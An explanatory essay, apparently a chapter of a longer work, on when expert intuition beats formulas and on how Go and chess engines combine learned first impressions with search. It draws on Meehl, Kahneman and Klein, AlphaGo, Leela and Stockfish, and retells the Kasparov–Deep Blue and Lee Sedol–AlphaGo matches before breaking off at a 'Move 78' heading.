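Kahneman's scepticism began with a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple formulas, for outcomes such as academic success or violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they predicted better in almost every study.

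Psychologists call the two methods clinical and statistical prediction. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl distinguish them by how the information is combined. In clinical prediction a person weighs it in their head, while statistical prediction uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation. Both can use the same information, including an interviewer's impressions, so a clinician's observations can still be useful when a formula makes the prediction.

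In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such comparisons, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the two did about equally well in 65, and the clinicians did better in 8. Formulas were clearly better at predicting suicide attempts, throat infections and the length of psychiatric hospital stays, among other things. Grove and Meehl conclude that the formula is almost invariably equal or superior. That is true, but because nearly half the studies were ties, the clinicians also equalled or beat the formula in 73. The case against the clinicians rests on the formula's 63 wins to their 8, and on formulas usually being cheaper when the two tie.

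The formulas had an obvious advantage because statisticians had usually fitted them to the true outcomes of earlier cases. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, removed this advantage. He used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality test. He estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, using only that clinician's answers and not the real diagnoses. This gave him a formula that modelled each clinician's judgement. On new cases, the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

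Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people are inconsistent. A clinician who sees the same file twice will often reach different conclusions, while the model applies her policy the same way every time.

A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a clinician has a rule of thumb that gives the right diagnosis for 70 patients in every 100, and a formula reproduces it exactly. With 20 of the 100 she departs from her rule for no good reason, perhaps because she is tired or the last patient is still on her mind. There are only two possible diagnoses, so each departure turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. The rule would have been right about 14 of the 20 and wrong about 6. Her score is therefore

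70 − 14 + 6 = 62,

while the formula scores 70. In general, if the rule is right in a share *a* of cases and she departs from it at random in a share *d*, her accuracy is

a − d(2a − 1).

So inconsistency makes her less accurate whenever her rule is better than a coin toss. If the rule were worse than a coin toss, the formula would do worse than she does, because it would apply the bad rule every time.

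Departing from the formula for a good reason can improve accuracy. In the example, the clinician would beat the formula if she were right in more than 10 of the 20 cases where she overruled it. Goldberg's clinicians responded to some real patterns that a weighted sum can't capture, but they evidently lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from those patterns.

The exact weights in a formula seem to matter less than one might think. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that formulas beat clinical intuition even when every cue gets the same weight. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) pooled results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. Kahneman and Klein cite a later version of this analysis as strong evidence that consistency explains much of the formulas' advantage.

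### A regular environment and a chance to learn it

The two schools also judged experts by different standards. Klein's school considered a fire captain an expert if colleagues said the fire would have spread less with him in charge. Meehl compared clinicians with a formula that made good use of the available information. A clinician can be much better than a novice and still be less accurate than the formula, so part of the disagreement was about standards rather than facts.

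Kahneman and Klein start from Simon's view that intuition is recognition. From this they conclude that skilled intuition has two conditions. There must be something to recognise, and the expert must have had the chance to learn it.

The first condition is a regular environment, where there are stable links between cues that could in principle be identified and what happens next. They call this high validity. The expert doesn't have to know what the cues are, and the outcome doesn't have to be certain. Poker has high validity even though the better player often loses a hand, because good bets pay off over time.

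The second condition is enough practice, with feedback that comes quickly and is hard to misread. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that people stop improving if they see only easy cases, as when a doctor spends 10,000 hours on elementary complaints. The well-known 10,000-hour figure comes from people who succeeded, who were probably more gifted than average. Some chess players have become grandmasters in about 3,000 hours.

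Feedback can also reinforce false beliefs. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues to confirm the hunches and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. He had plenty of practice and quick, apparently clear results, but they strengthened his false belief that he could detect the disease early. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

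### A firefighter, a stock picker and a chess player

Experienced firefighters do well on both conditions. Buildings usually show some signs before they collapse. One officer in Klein's interviews ordered his men off a factory roof because it felt spongy. Inexperienced crews can't judge this because all roofs feel spongy to them. Feedback can be fast too. When water hits the seat of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. At the same factory it didn't, so the officer knew the fire was further inside. But a commander never learns what would have happened if he had given a different order. The 1985 study also did not measure how often the officers were right, so the case for trusting them rests mainly on the argument that such cues exist and can be learned. That argument does not extend to kinds of fire they have never met, like the one at the pumping station.

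A stock picker fails the first condition. If public information showed that a share was going to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. People can't learn a pattern that isn't there, however much they practise, but luck can make it look as if they have. If 1,000 stock pickers each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 of them would beat it five years running (1,000 / 2^5). Their records would look like skill, and most of them would probably believe they were skilled. Kahneman and Klein allow that a financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will succeed commercially. But knowing the firm isn't enough to judge whether its shares are underpriced.

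Chess meets both conditions better than almost any other activity. The rules never change, the same patterns recur, and a player can review every game. But grandmasters had trouble winning with a queen against a rook, so Kahneman and Klein go too far when they suggest that a chess master won't meet a genuinely new challenge. The ending is perfectly regular, so it meets the first condition, but the players lacked practice against a defender good enough to expose their errors.

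Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise, and think it is the rule. Auditors are good at checking accounts receivable and may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. One should therefore apply the two conditions to individual tasks, because a profession rarely meets or fails them as a whole.

### Confidence is a poor guide

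Kahneman and Klein agree that experts can't tell by feel which of their intuitions to trust, because a mistaken intuition comes to mind in the same way as a skilled one and feels no different. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. A quick calculation would show that it costs 5 cents, but about half the students at top universities and up to 90 percent elsewhere got it wrong.

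Confidence often reflects how well the evidence fits together, regardless of its quality. Several weak clues that repeat one another can therefore make a person very sure. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were almost useless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90 percent confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70 percent of the time.

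Klein thinks the experts he has studied are less prone to this. Weather forecasters and engineers often decline to judge matters outside their field, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer for their errors. Both men also accept that real experts are good at noticing when a situation is odd, as the officer in the hot, quiet house did. Noticing that one's own intuition is unfounded is a different ability, and even experts don't seem to have much of it. Both men recommend the premortem as an aid, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member takes two minutes to write down why.

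### When to use the formula

On this account, formulas should beat people in two kinds of environment. The first is where the cues are weak. A statistician can find regularities too faint for a person to notice, and a formula will apply them consistently. In lending, for example, few borrowers default and the signs are faint, and formulas have largely replaced loan officers, making decisions faster and fairer. The second is where the environment is almost perfectly predictable, as with airport trains, which run without drivers. People do worse there because their attention lapses.

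Kahneman and Klein doubt that clinicians miss strong cues that a formula uses, because people with enough practice and quick feedback generally find such cues themselves. They also say a good formula requires, among other things, a measurable outcome, similar past cases and conditions that won't soon change. A fire commander's work offers little of this. Someone also still has to supervise the formula, but operators grow less vigilant when a machine is in charge, which is one source of automation bias.

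### Objections and later tests

The first condition can become circular. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock began his long study of political forecasting, nobody knew whether experts would do well. They turned out to be no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein infer that the environment must be too irregular. But if the experts' failure is the evidence for irregularity, we can't also use irregularity to predict their failure. We need independent evidence, and a formula can provide some, because if it predicts better than chance, the environment contains valid cues.

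Baseball scouts have ample opportunity to learn which players will succeed, and the sport records results in great detail. Yet Kahneman and Klein themselves report that scouts and managers, despite ample experience and valid cues, often overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to a player's looks. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that talented people will eventually develop skill wherever cues and feedback are good. One could reply that the feedback is slow, since a scout waits years to learn how a young player turns out.

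Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis raises a different problem. The studies they pooled break a judge's accuracy into parts. Leaving out a smaller term for patterns that a weighted sum misses,

accuracy ≈ R_e × G × R_s.

Here R_e is how predictable the outcome is from the cues, G is how well the judge's weights match the best ones, and R_s is how consistently the judge applies them. Goldberg's method amounts to raising R_s to 1. Only G and R_s depend on the judge, and Karelaia and Hogarth find that people can reach similar levels of cognitive performance in noisy and predictable environments. If so, the practical warning about noisy fields still holds, but mainly because an irregular environment limits a person's accuracy more than it limits what the person can learn. A judge with G and R_s both at 0.9 would have an accuracy of 0.73 where R_e is 0.9, but only 0.24 where it is 0.3. Karelaia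 and Hogarth also find that information about the task itself is the most effective feedback. This qualifies the second condition, since quick feedback on results may teach less than an explanation of how the cues relate to the outcome.

A medical experiment supports the idea that experts have learned to pick out cues by eye. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004, described by Larrick and Feiler) gave doctors a photograph of a skin disease, a written list of every feature visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Only some of the listed features mattered to the diagnosis. Junior doctors diagnosed more accurately when they read the list first, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than with the photograph alone. They had apparently learned to notice the relevant features and ignore the others, and the list interfered with this.

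But experience doesn't seem to remove the inconsistency that Goldberg found. In a meta-analysis of linear formulas, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) found that models of judges were more accurate than the judges themselves, for both experts and novices. So an expert whose field meets both conditions may have real skill and still do worse than a formula built from her own past judgements.

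## What search adds to an engine's first impression

Psychologists can't stop a grandmaster from calculating, so to study how much of his strength comes from recognition, they can only give him less time. But a programmer can switch off an engine's search, have it play its first choice every time, and measure how much weaker it gets. This test would have been pointless for most of the history of computer chess, because engines formed hardly any first impression before searching.

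### Deep Blue and the problem of Go

IBM's Deep Blue had the same two parts as Shannon's program of 1950, search and evaluation. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, explain in *Deep Blue* (2002) that its evaluation combined some 8,000 features of a position, which people had chosen and largely weighted by hand. Its special-purpose chips examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. With 35 legal moves at each turn and perfect pruning, that is enough to look about 13 turns ahead, or six or seven moves by each side, and Deep Blue followed forcing lines further.

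The method did not carry over to Go, because the tree grows much faster and nobody managed to write down good rules for judging who stands better. Professionals judge this well, but much of what they know is tacit. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, Go programs stayed at about the level of a strong amateur for years. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the moves that have looked best so far. Its early form evaluated a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end. Plaat, who grew up with minimax, describes the change as an upset, because the older programs tried every move in case a harmless-looking one hid an attack, while the new method was designed to leave moves out. Monte Carlo tree search made Go programs much stronger, but they were still no match for the best professionals.

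### AlphaGo's learned impressions

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, added neural networks to this search. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes how DeepMind trained them. One of them, the policy network, identifies moves that look promising at first sight. It was trained on about 30 million moves by strong human players until it could estimate how likely such a player was to choose each move in any position. A second version then played over a million games against earlier copies of itself, and training made it more likely to repeat the moves it had chosen in games it won and less likely to repeat those from games it lost.

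A value network estimates from the position alone who is winning. DeepMind had the improved policy network play another 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict the game's winner from it.

During a real game, the search used the policy network to suggest moves and the value network to score the positions it reached. A faster, cruder policy also played some of these positions out to the end to give a second estimate. The suggestions came from the network trained to imitate people, although the self-play version was the stronger player. DeepMind guessed that people's more varied choices guide a search better than a strong preference for one move.

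### How the search decides where to look

The search builds its tree one visit at a time. In the simpler form that AlphaGo's successors use, each visit starts from the position on the board and follows one line until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The value network scores this position, and the program adds the score to the running average of every move along the line. To choose which move to follow at each step, it computes

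score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

for every move and takes the highest. Q is the average value of the visits to that move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the move's prior probability, which comes from the policy network. The move has had n visits, and all the moves in that position together have had N. The number c sets how willing the search is to try neglected moves. In the version for AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, shogi and Go, c rises slowly as the search goes on, according to Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*.

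Suppose c is 2 and there are three candidate moves. A is the obvious move, with a prior of 0.60. B is a reasonable alternative, with a prior of 0.30. C is a sacrifice that looks bad, with a prior of 0.10, but is actually the best move. For simplicity, every visit to A returns a value of 0.2, every visit to B 0.1 and every visit to C 0.7. A move with no visits has a value of 0. The first visit goes to A because it has the highest prior.

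| Visits so far (A, B, C) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.28 | B |
| 8, 3, 0 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.66 | C |
| 8, 3, 1 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.05 | C |
| 8, 3, 9 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 | A |
| 10, 4, 11 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.78 | C |

C gets none of the first eleven visits, but √N keeps growing while C's count stays at zero, so the search eventually tries it. That visit returns a good evaluation, and C receives the next eight visits too. After 25 visits C leads A by 11 to 10, and after 100 it has about 70. The program plays the move with the most visits, so it plays C instead of the policy network's first choice.

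This depends on the first visit to C returning a good value. If it had returned −0.5, because the sacrifice's benefit appears only many moves later, the search would not have tried C again until about the eightieth visit. A discouraging early result can delay a good move much longer than a poor first impression alone.

### With the search switched off

AlphaGo's policy networks could play without search, choosing each move from the current position alone. Dean reports that the network trained on human games won 11 percent of its games against Pachi, a Go program that used tree search but no deep learning. The version trained by self-play won 85 percent. So a program without search could beat one that used it, although Pachi rarely beat the strongest human players.

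DeepMind's 2017 paper *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reported the same test for AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely from games against itself. The full system had an Elo rating of 5,185, and its network without search had 3,055. Under the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. The formula is unreliable for gaps this large, but the result does mean that the network alone had practically no chance. It was still nearly as strong as the full version of AlphaGo, with search, that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which had a rating of 3,144 on the same scale.

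A chess tournament reported in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar pattern. It included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same method. Each of the two played in three forms, using the policy network alone, the value network alone, or a search of 400 visits per move. The ratings apply only within this tournament.

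| Engine | Policy network only | Value network only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela's policy network should score about 4 points in 100 games against Leela with a search of 400 visits. That is a tiny search, since Deep Blue examined 400 positions in two millionths of a second. A little search can add so much because the networks choose sensible moves to examine and evaluate the results well. Leela's value network without search also came close to AlphaZero with search, much as AlphaGo Zero's network had caught up with the first AlphaGo.

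The first impression improves partly because search trains it. After each search in training, AlphaGo Zero's successors adjust the policy network so that each move's probability shifts towards its share of the visits. In the example above, C's probability would rise from 0.10 towards 0.70. The next time a similar position came up, the network would suggest the sacrifice much sooner. This resembles Simon's account of how a chess player comes to recall what he once had to work out slowly.

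### Grandmaster play without search

Ruoss and colleagues went further and tried to train a single network to reproduce the results of another engine's search. They downloaded 10 million human games from the website Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. The engine Stockfish 16 spent a twentieth of a second on each legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one machine 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and chooses the move with the highest estimate.

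Memory can't explain how well the network plays, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap. First, people resign when they are hopelessly behind, but programs play on, and the network had trouble finishing won games. If several moves all lead to a near-certain win, the network rates them almost equally, so it could keep switching between plans without ever giving checkmate. Second, few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Third, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more effectively than people do.

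Ruoss and colleagues did not test which of these matters most, but they patched the first problem. When the network rated its top five moves above 99 percent and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. The 2895 rating therefore includes a little help from search, though only in games that were already won. The rating against programs is a fairer measure of what the network lacks. In that group, Stockfish scored 2713 with the same short time limit it had used to produce the training data, about 400 points more than the network.

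A first impression also depends on having seen similar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size but removed every position with unusual material, such as three white queens, from its training data. The network chose Stockfish's top move 56 percent of the time on ordinary positions, about 30 percent on positions with unusual material, and 2 percent on artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks. Some of these positions have several good moves, so a different choice need not be a mistake. The network did nearly as well as usual on puzzles with unusual material, and it made legal moves 90 percent of the time even on the crowded boards. But in full games of a variant with shuffled starting positions, engines that search did better than the network. The fire officers at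 the oil pumping station had much the same trouble, because their experience didn't cover the fire they faced.

The strongest chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from one computer chess list.

### Plaskett's puzzle

Stockfish relies more on search, and Leela relies more on its first impression of a position. In tournament games in 2021, Stockfish examined about 150 million positions a second and Leela about 140,000. After annotating 40 games between them, the chess master Bill Jordan concluded that "Stockfish represents calculation" and that Leela represents intuition.

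Maharaj and colleagues compared the two engines on a famous chess problem that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Several leading grandmasters failed to solve it before Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, worked it out during a break in the park. White can force checkmate in 15 moves, but the line involves giving up a knight while already behind in material and promoting pawns to pieces other than queens.

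Stockfish 14 took a while too. On the original version of the puzzle, after more than a minute, the winning move was not even among its top five, and the engine judged White to be losing. After 18 minutes it found the move. (A small flaw in the original lets Black escape mate, though White still wins. On a corrected version, Stockfish found the forced mate after about 24 minutes and nearly 1.9 billion positions.)

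Leela did not find the mate in the corrected version after searching 60 million positions. That was about 34 times as much computing as Stockfish had received, by the hardware conversion rate that engine tournaments use. Leela's policy network gave the winning move a prior of 7.4 percent and a more natural knight capture 15.8 percent, but the capture then received 92.5 percent of the search. The priors alone don't explain this split. As in the example with C, the right move looked bad until the search had covered the whole line, and the selection rule kept sending visits elsewhere.

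Leela came closer to finding the mate than its failure suggests. When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. In the failed attempt, Leela had already searched about 4.4 million positions following that move. Its first impression greatly reduced the search needed after the first move, but had greatly hindered the search before then.

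One puzzle can't show which method is better in general, especially when its composer designed it to hide the solution, and both engines have changed since 2021. Other positions favour a good first impression, such as fortresses, in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can't break down. A search that counts the extra pieces at the end of every line may keep showing an advantage for the stronger side. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report on a newer Leela network, gives an example in which the network finds the only move that reaches a fortress and evaluates the game as drawn.

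Jordan's contrast is also too simple, since Stockfish relies on impressions as well as calculation. It was slow to solve the puzzle because it sorts moves by how promising they look and searches the lowest-ranked ones less deeply. Since version 12, it has also evaluated millions of positions a second with a small neural network, which learned to predict the score Stockfish's older evaluation would give after a moderately deep search.

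### Looking ahead inside the network

An engine may still do some looking ahead with its search switched off, because its network could have learned to do this in the single pass that turns a position into a choice of move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network. They collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on a different square. If the network computes this sequence, it should internally represent the rook's square before the knight has moved.

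Leela's design makes this testable, because the network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move. They then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original one to see how the probability of the right first move changed. Copying the square of the player's second move, such as the rook's in the example, typically had the same effect as lowering that probability from 50 to 13 percent. Copying most other squares had far less effect.

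They also found one component that often passes information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. They then trained a simple program to identify the second move's square from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when they applied the same method to a network with random settings.

This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. It is less clear whether this amounts to search. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where looking ahead was likely to help, studied only one line of play in each, and could not describe the procedure the network follows. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker signs that the network represents moves up to seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns. When two continuations were about equally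 good, the network also represented both. But Cruz concedes that the tests can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Any such look-ahead is also unreliable. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the same network would choose after each of its 15 layers of processing. In 8,648 hard puzzles, it had the right move at an earlier layer but dropped it by the end, even though the signs of looking ahead were still there. Most of the right moves were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safe play, sensible in most games, overrode the solution. When they weakened this preference inside the network, it solved 72 percent of the puzzles where it had dropped the right move. People make a similar mistake when they miss an unusual checkmate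 because a familiar one is available.

Very little search would have corrected most of these mistakes. The network also estimates the value of a position, and in 97 percent of the lost puzzles it gave a better value to the position after the right move than to the one after the move it suggested. A program that compared those two positions would have picked the right move. With the full search that Leela uses in training, the right move got the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles.

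In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a simpler error in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate immediately with a queen move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. The researchers traced the error to the network giving too much weight to a defensive task. A beginner who tried the queen move would see that it ended the game.

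### A difference of degree

The contrast between human intuition and machine search fits Deep Blue fairly well but fits the engines since AlphaGo badly. These engines have learned first impressions good enough to beat most human players without any search, and they use these impressions to decide where to search, as Simon thought chess masters do. They differ from people mainly in how much they search. A master can examine very few positions before moving, while Leela examines over a hundred thousand a second and Stockfish a thousand times more than that. An engine can therefore check its first impression far more thoroughly than a person can, although Plaskett's puzzle shows that a bad impression can still misdirect the search.

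The work on Leela's network also makes it harder to define intuition by contrasting it with search. People can't report the steps behind an intuition, but there may still be some. Leela's policy network doesn't output any steps either, and researchers had to alter its internal numbers to find evidence of them. A grandmaster's first idea may likewise involve some looking ahead that the player doesn't notice, but no one has yet been able to test this by altering activity in a grandmaster's brain in the same way.

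## How Kasparov and Lee Sedol read the machine's moves

A person playing against an engine sees only its moves. A strange move may come from a calculation too deep for any person, an ordinary misjudgement or a fault in the program, and the player can have no way to tell which. Garry Kasparov faced this problem in May 1997, when he lost a six-game chess match to Deep Blue by 3½ to 2½. Lee Sedol faced it in March 2016, when he lost a five-game Go match to AlphaGo by 4 to 1. Popular accounts of both matches focus on a few moves and get some of the facts wrong.

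### A rook move in a lost position

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, and he won the first game of the rematch too. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* reproduces the moves. Near the end, Kasparov had two pawns side by side, each two squares from becoming a queen. On its 44th move, Deep Blue moved its rook to d1, where it did nothing useful against them. The game ended after Kasparov pushed one of the pawns in reply.

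Murray Campbell, one of the engineers who built Deep Blue, told the statistician Nate Silver for a book published in 2012 that a fault in the program caused the move. In a broadcast by UALR Public Radio (2014), Campbell says that any chess expert in the audience could see Deep Blue was going to lose in the long run. The program was working on a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second it switched to a different one.

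Kasparov knew nothing of this in 1997. In Silver's book, Frederic Friedel, an adviser to Kasparov, recalls him asking that evening how a computer could commit suicide like that. His team looked at the natural alternative and found that it also lost, though only after a long series of moves. They concluded that Deep Blue must have calculated the whole series.

They could have spotted a weakness in this explanation at the time. A program that finds every line losing will normally choose the one that loses most slowly. Deep calculation might explain why Deep Blue evaluated the long defence as lost, but not why it chose a line that lost at once, which an error explains better.

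### The pawns Deep Blue left alone

In the second game, Deep Blue could have sent its queen into Kasparov's position to win pawns, as most chess programs of the time would have done. Instead, it exchanged a pair of pawns and then moved a bishop to a square where it stifled Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov did not believe a machine would pass up material for a quiet advantage. He asked to see the program's records and hinted to reporters that a person had intervened, comparing the moves to the "hand of God" goal that Diego Maradona scored with his fist in 1986.

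Kasparov resigned a few moves later. By the next day analysts had found that he could probably have drawn by repeatedly checking Deep Blue's king, because the program had just moved it to the wrong square. Kasparov said the program's earlier play had impressed him so much that he didn't think there was an escape.

In one game, Kasparov first underestimated the computer, thinking its quiet moves were too good for a machine, and then overestimated it, trusting it not to have left him a draw. These beliefs are consistent if he really thought a grandmaster was helping it, but even a grandmaster could have overlooked the series of checks that would have drawn the game.

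IBM withheld Deep Blue's detailed logs until after it had dismantled the machine, which did little to calm suspicion. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports that later analysis of the logs found several big mistakes by the machine. Such logs list the moves a program considered and the scores it gave them. They can show how a search arrived at a move, but a sceptic may still doubt them because IBM held them back. Modern engines provide better evidence, since anyone can run them on the games. Kasparov did so for his 2017 book on the match. He ended up with more respect for Deep Blue's builders and a lower opinion of both his own play and the machine's.

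Popular accounts often confuse Kasparov's first two games against Deep Blue. TIME, for example, suggests that the move that made Kasparov suspect cheating may have been a glitch. But he suspected cheating because of the quiet moves in game 2, while the bug Campbell described involved the rook move in game 1. According to The Conversation, the team had fixed the bug before game 2.

| Claim | What supports it |
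|---|---|
| Deep Blue made a pointless rook move at the end of game 1 | The score of the game |
| A program fault produced the rook move | Campbell's recollection, published 15 years later |
| Kasparov suspected human help in game 2 | His own statements during the match |
| He resigned a position he could probably have drawn | Analysis from the days after the game |
| Deep Blue made several big mistakes | Study of the logs after their late release |
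| The rook move led Kasparov to resign game 2 | An inference about his state of mind, made years later |

The last claim, that a bug beat the world champion, makes the story famous. It may be true, but Kasparov's own explanation, that Deep Blue's play in game 2 had impressed him, accounts for the resignation without the rook move. He also had four more games in which to recover, and he lost only one of them.

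### Move 37

Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, expected to win easily. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, admits he thought the match was a casual experiment. His only doubt was whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1, according to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*. AlphaGo won the first game. In the second, on 10 March, it played the move people still talk about.

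The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players learn to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. Pressing from that high up seems to give the opponent the territory underneath.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes two recollections from DeepMind staff. David Silver, who was in Seoul, said in a 2020 interview that shocked players wondered whether the team member placing AlphaGo's stones by hand had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot watched in London, where a colleague, Lucas Baker, was explaining the games to the office. Baker was taken aback and stopped talking for a moment. People in the office then spent an hour or two, in Lanctot's words, "discussing and rationalizing what AlphaGo's plan was or could be".

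The live commentators reacted similarly. A commenter on the forum post *What was so great about Move 37* sums up their reactions as "misclick", then "I don't understand", then "this is known to be bad", and finally grudging acceptance. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a poster repeats a rumour that the Chinese champion Gu Li and his colleagues laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, but it is not certain which one.

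Fan Hui, who had advised DeepMind since losing 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, was quicker to understand the move. According to Cade Metz's report from Seoul for *Wired*, it puzzled him at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. "It's not a human move," he told Metz, and he repeatedly called it beautiful. Fan had spent months looking at AlphaGo's games, so he may have recognised something that the commentators had not had a chance to learn. He also knew from experience how strong the program was, so he was likely to look for a good reason behind the move.

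Lee was out of the room when AlphaGo played the move. After he returned, he took 12 to 15 minutes to reply, depending on the account. The long pause shows that he took the move seriously, but not what he thought of it. He later resigned when he was a few points behind. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reports that he said at the press conference that he was speechless and had never felt he was leading. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying later that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move convinced him it was creative.

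Players soon found reasons for the shoulder hit. On the same day, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf wrote a blog post, *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016), about the program's disregard for convention. At move 15, AlphaGo had made an exchange that people normally play much later. Kierulf argued that the shoulder hit, together with another stone, made this early exchange work, and he counted about ten points of territory that AlphaGo eventually got there.

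Analysis by later engines broadly supports AlphaGo's move 37. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports an analysis by KataGo, a free program much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. So move 37 was good, though perhaps played slightly too early, and a present-day engine finds it easily.

Hassabis (2026) gives the legend's stronger version in *From games to biology and beyond*, where he calls the move decisive and says that a hundred or so moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. He runs DeepMind, so he is not a neutral judge. The move was decisive only if AlphaGo's next-best move would have lost its advantage, and KataGo's approval doesn't show that. A stone near the middle of the board is also likely to matter at some point in the next hundred moves, even if nobody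 planned it.

### One chance in 10,000

After the match Google, which owns DeepMind, announced that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, as did Lee's move 78 in game 4. The figure comes from AlphaGo's policy network, so it measures how rare the move would be among strong human players, not how good it is, though people often quote it as a measure of genius.

A player choosing at random among the roughly 250 legal moves would pick any given one about once in 250 tries. By the network's estimate, strong players were 40 times less likely than that to play move 37. They had learned to avoid moves of that type, rather than simply overlooking this one. They were usually right to do so, because most moves that experts never play are terrible. A very low probability is therefore, on its own, evidence against a move.

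It is also an obstacle for the engine's search. In the simplified rule from the last section, with c set at 2, a move that the search has not yet tried gets a bonus of 2 × P × √N, where P is the policy network's probability and N the number of visits so far. Suppose the best-looking move has an average value 0.2 higher than the one the search assumes for untried moves. A move with a P of 0.0001 then gets its first visit when

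2 × 0.0001 × √N = 0.2, or N = 1,000,000.

AlphaGo's real settings were different, so this only shows the size of the problem. The search evidently examined move 37 often enough for a good evaluation to outweigh the move's low probability. Three days later, it failed to do the same for one of Lee's moves.

### Move 78

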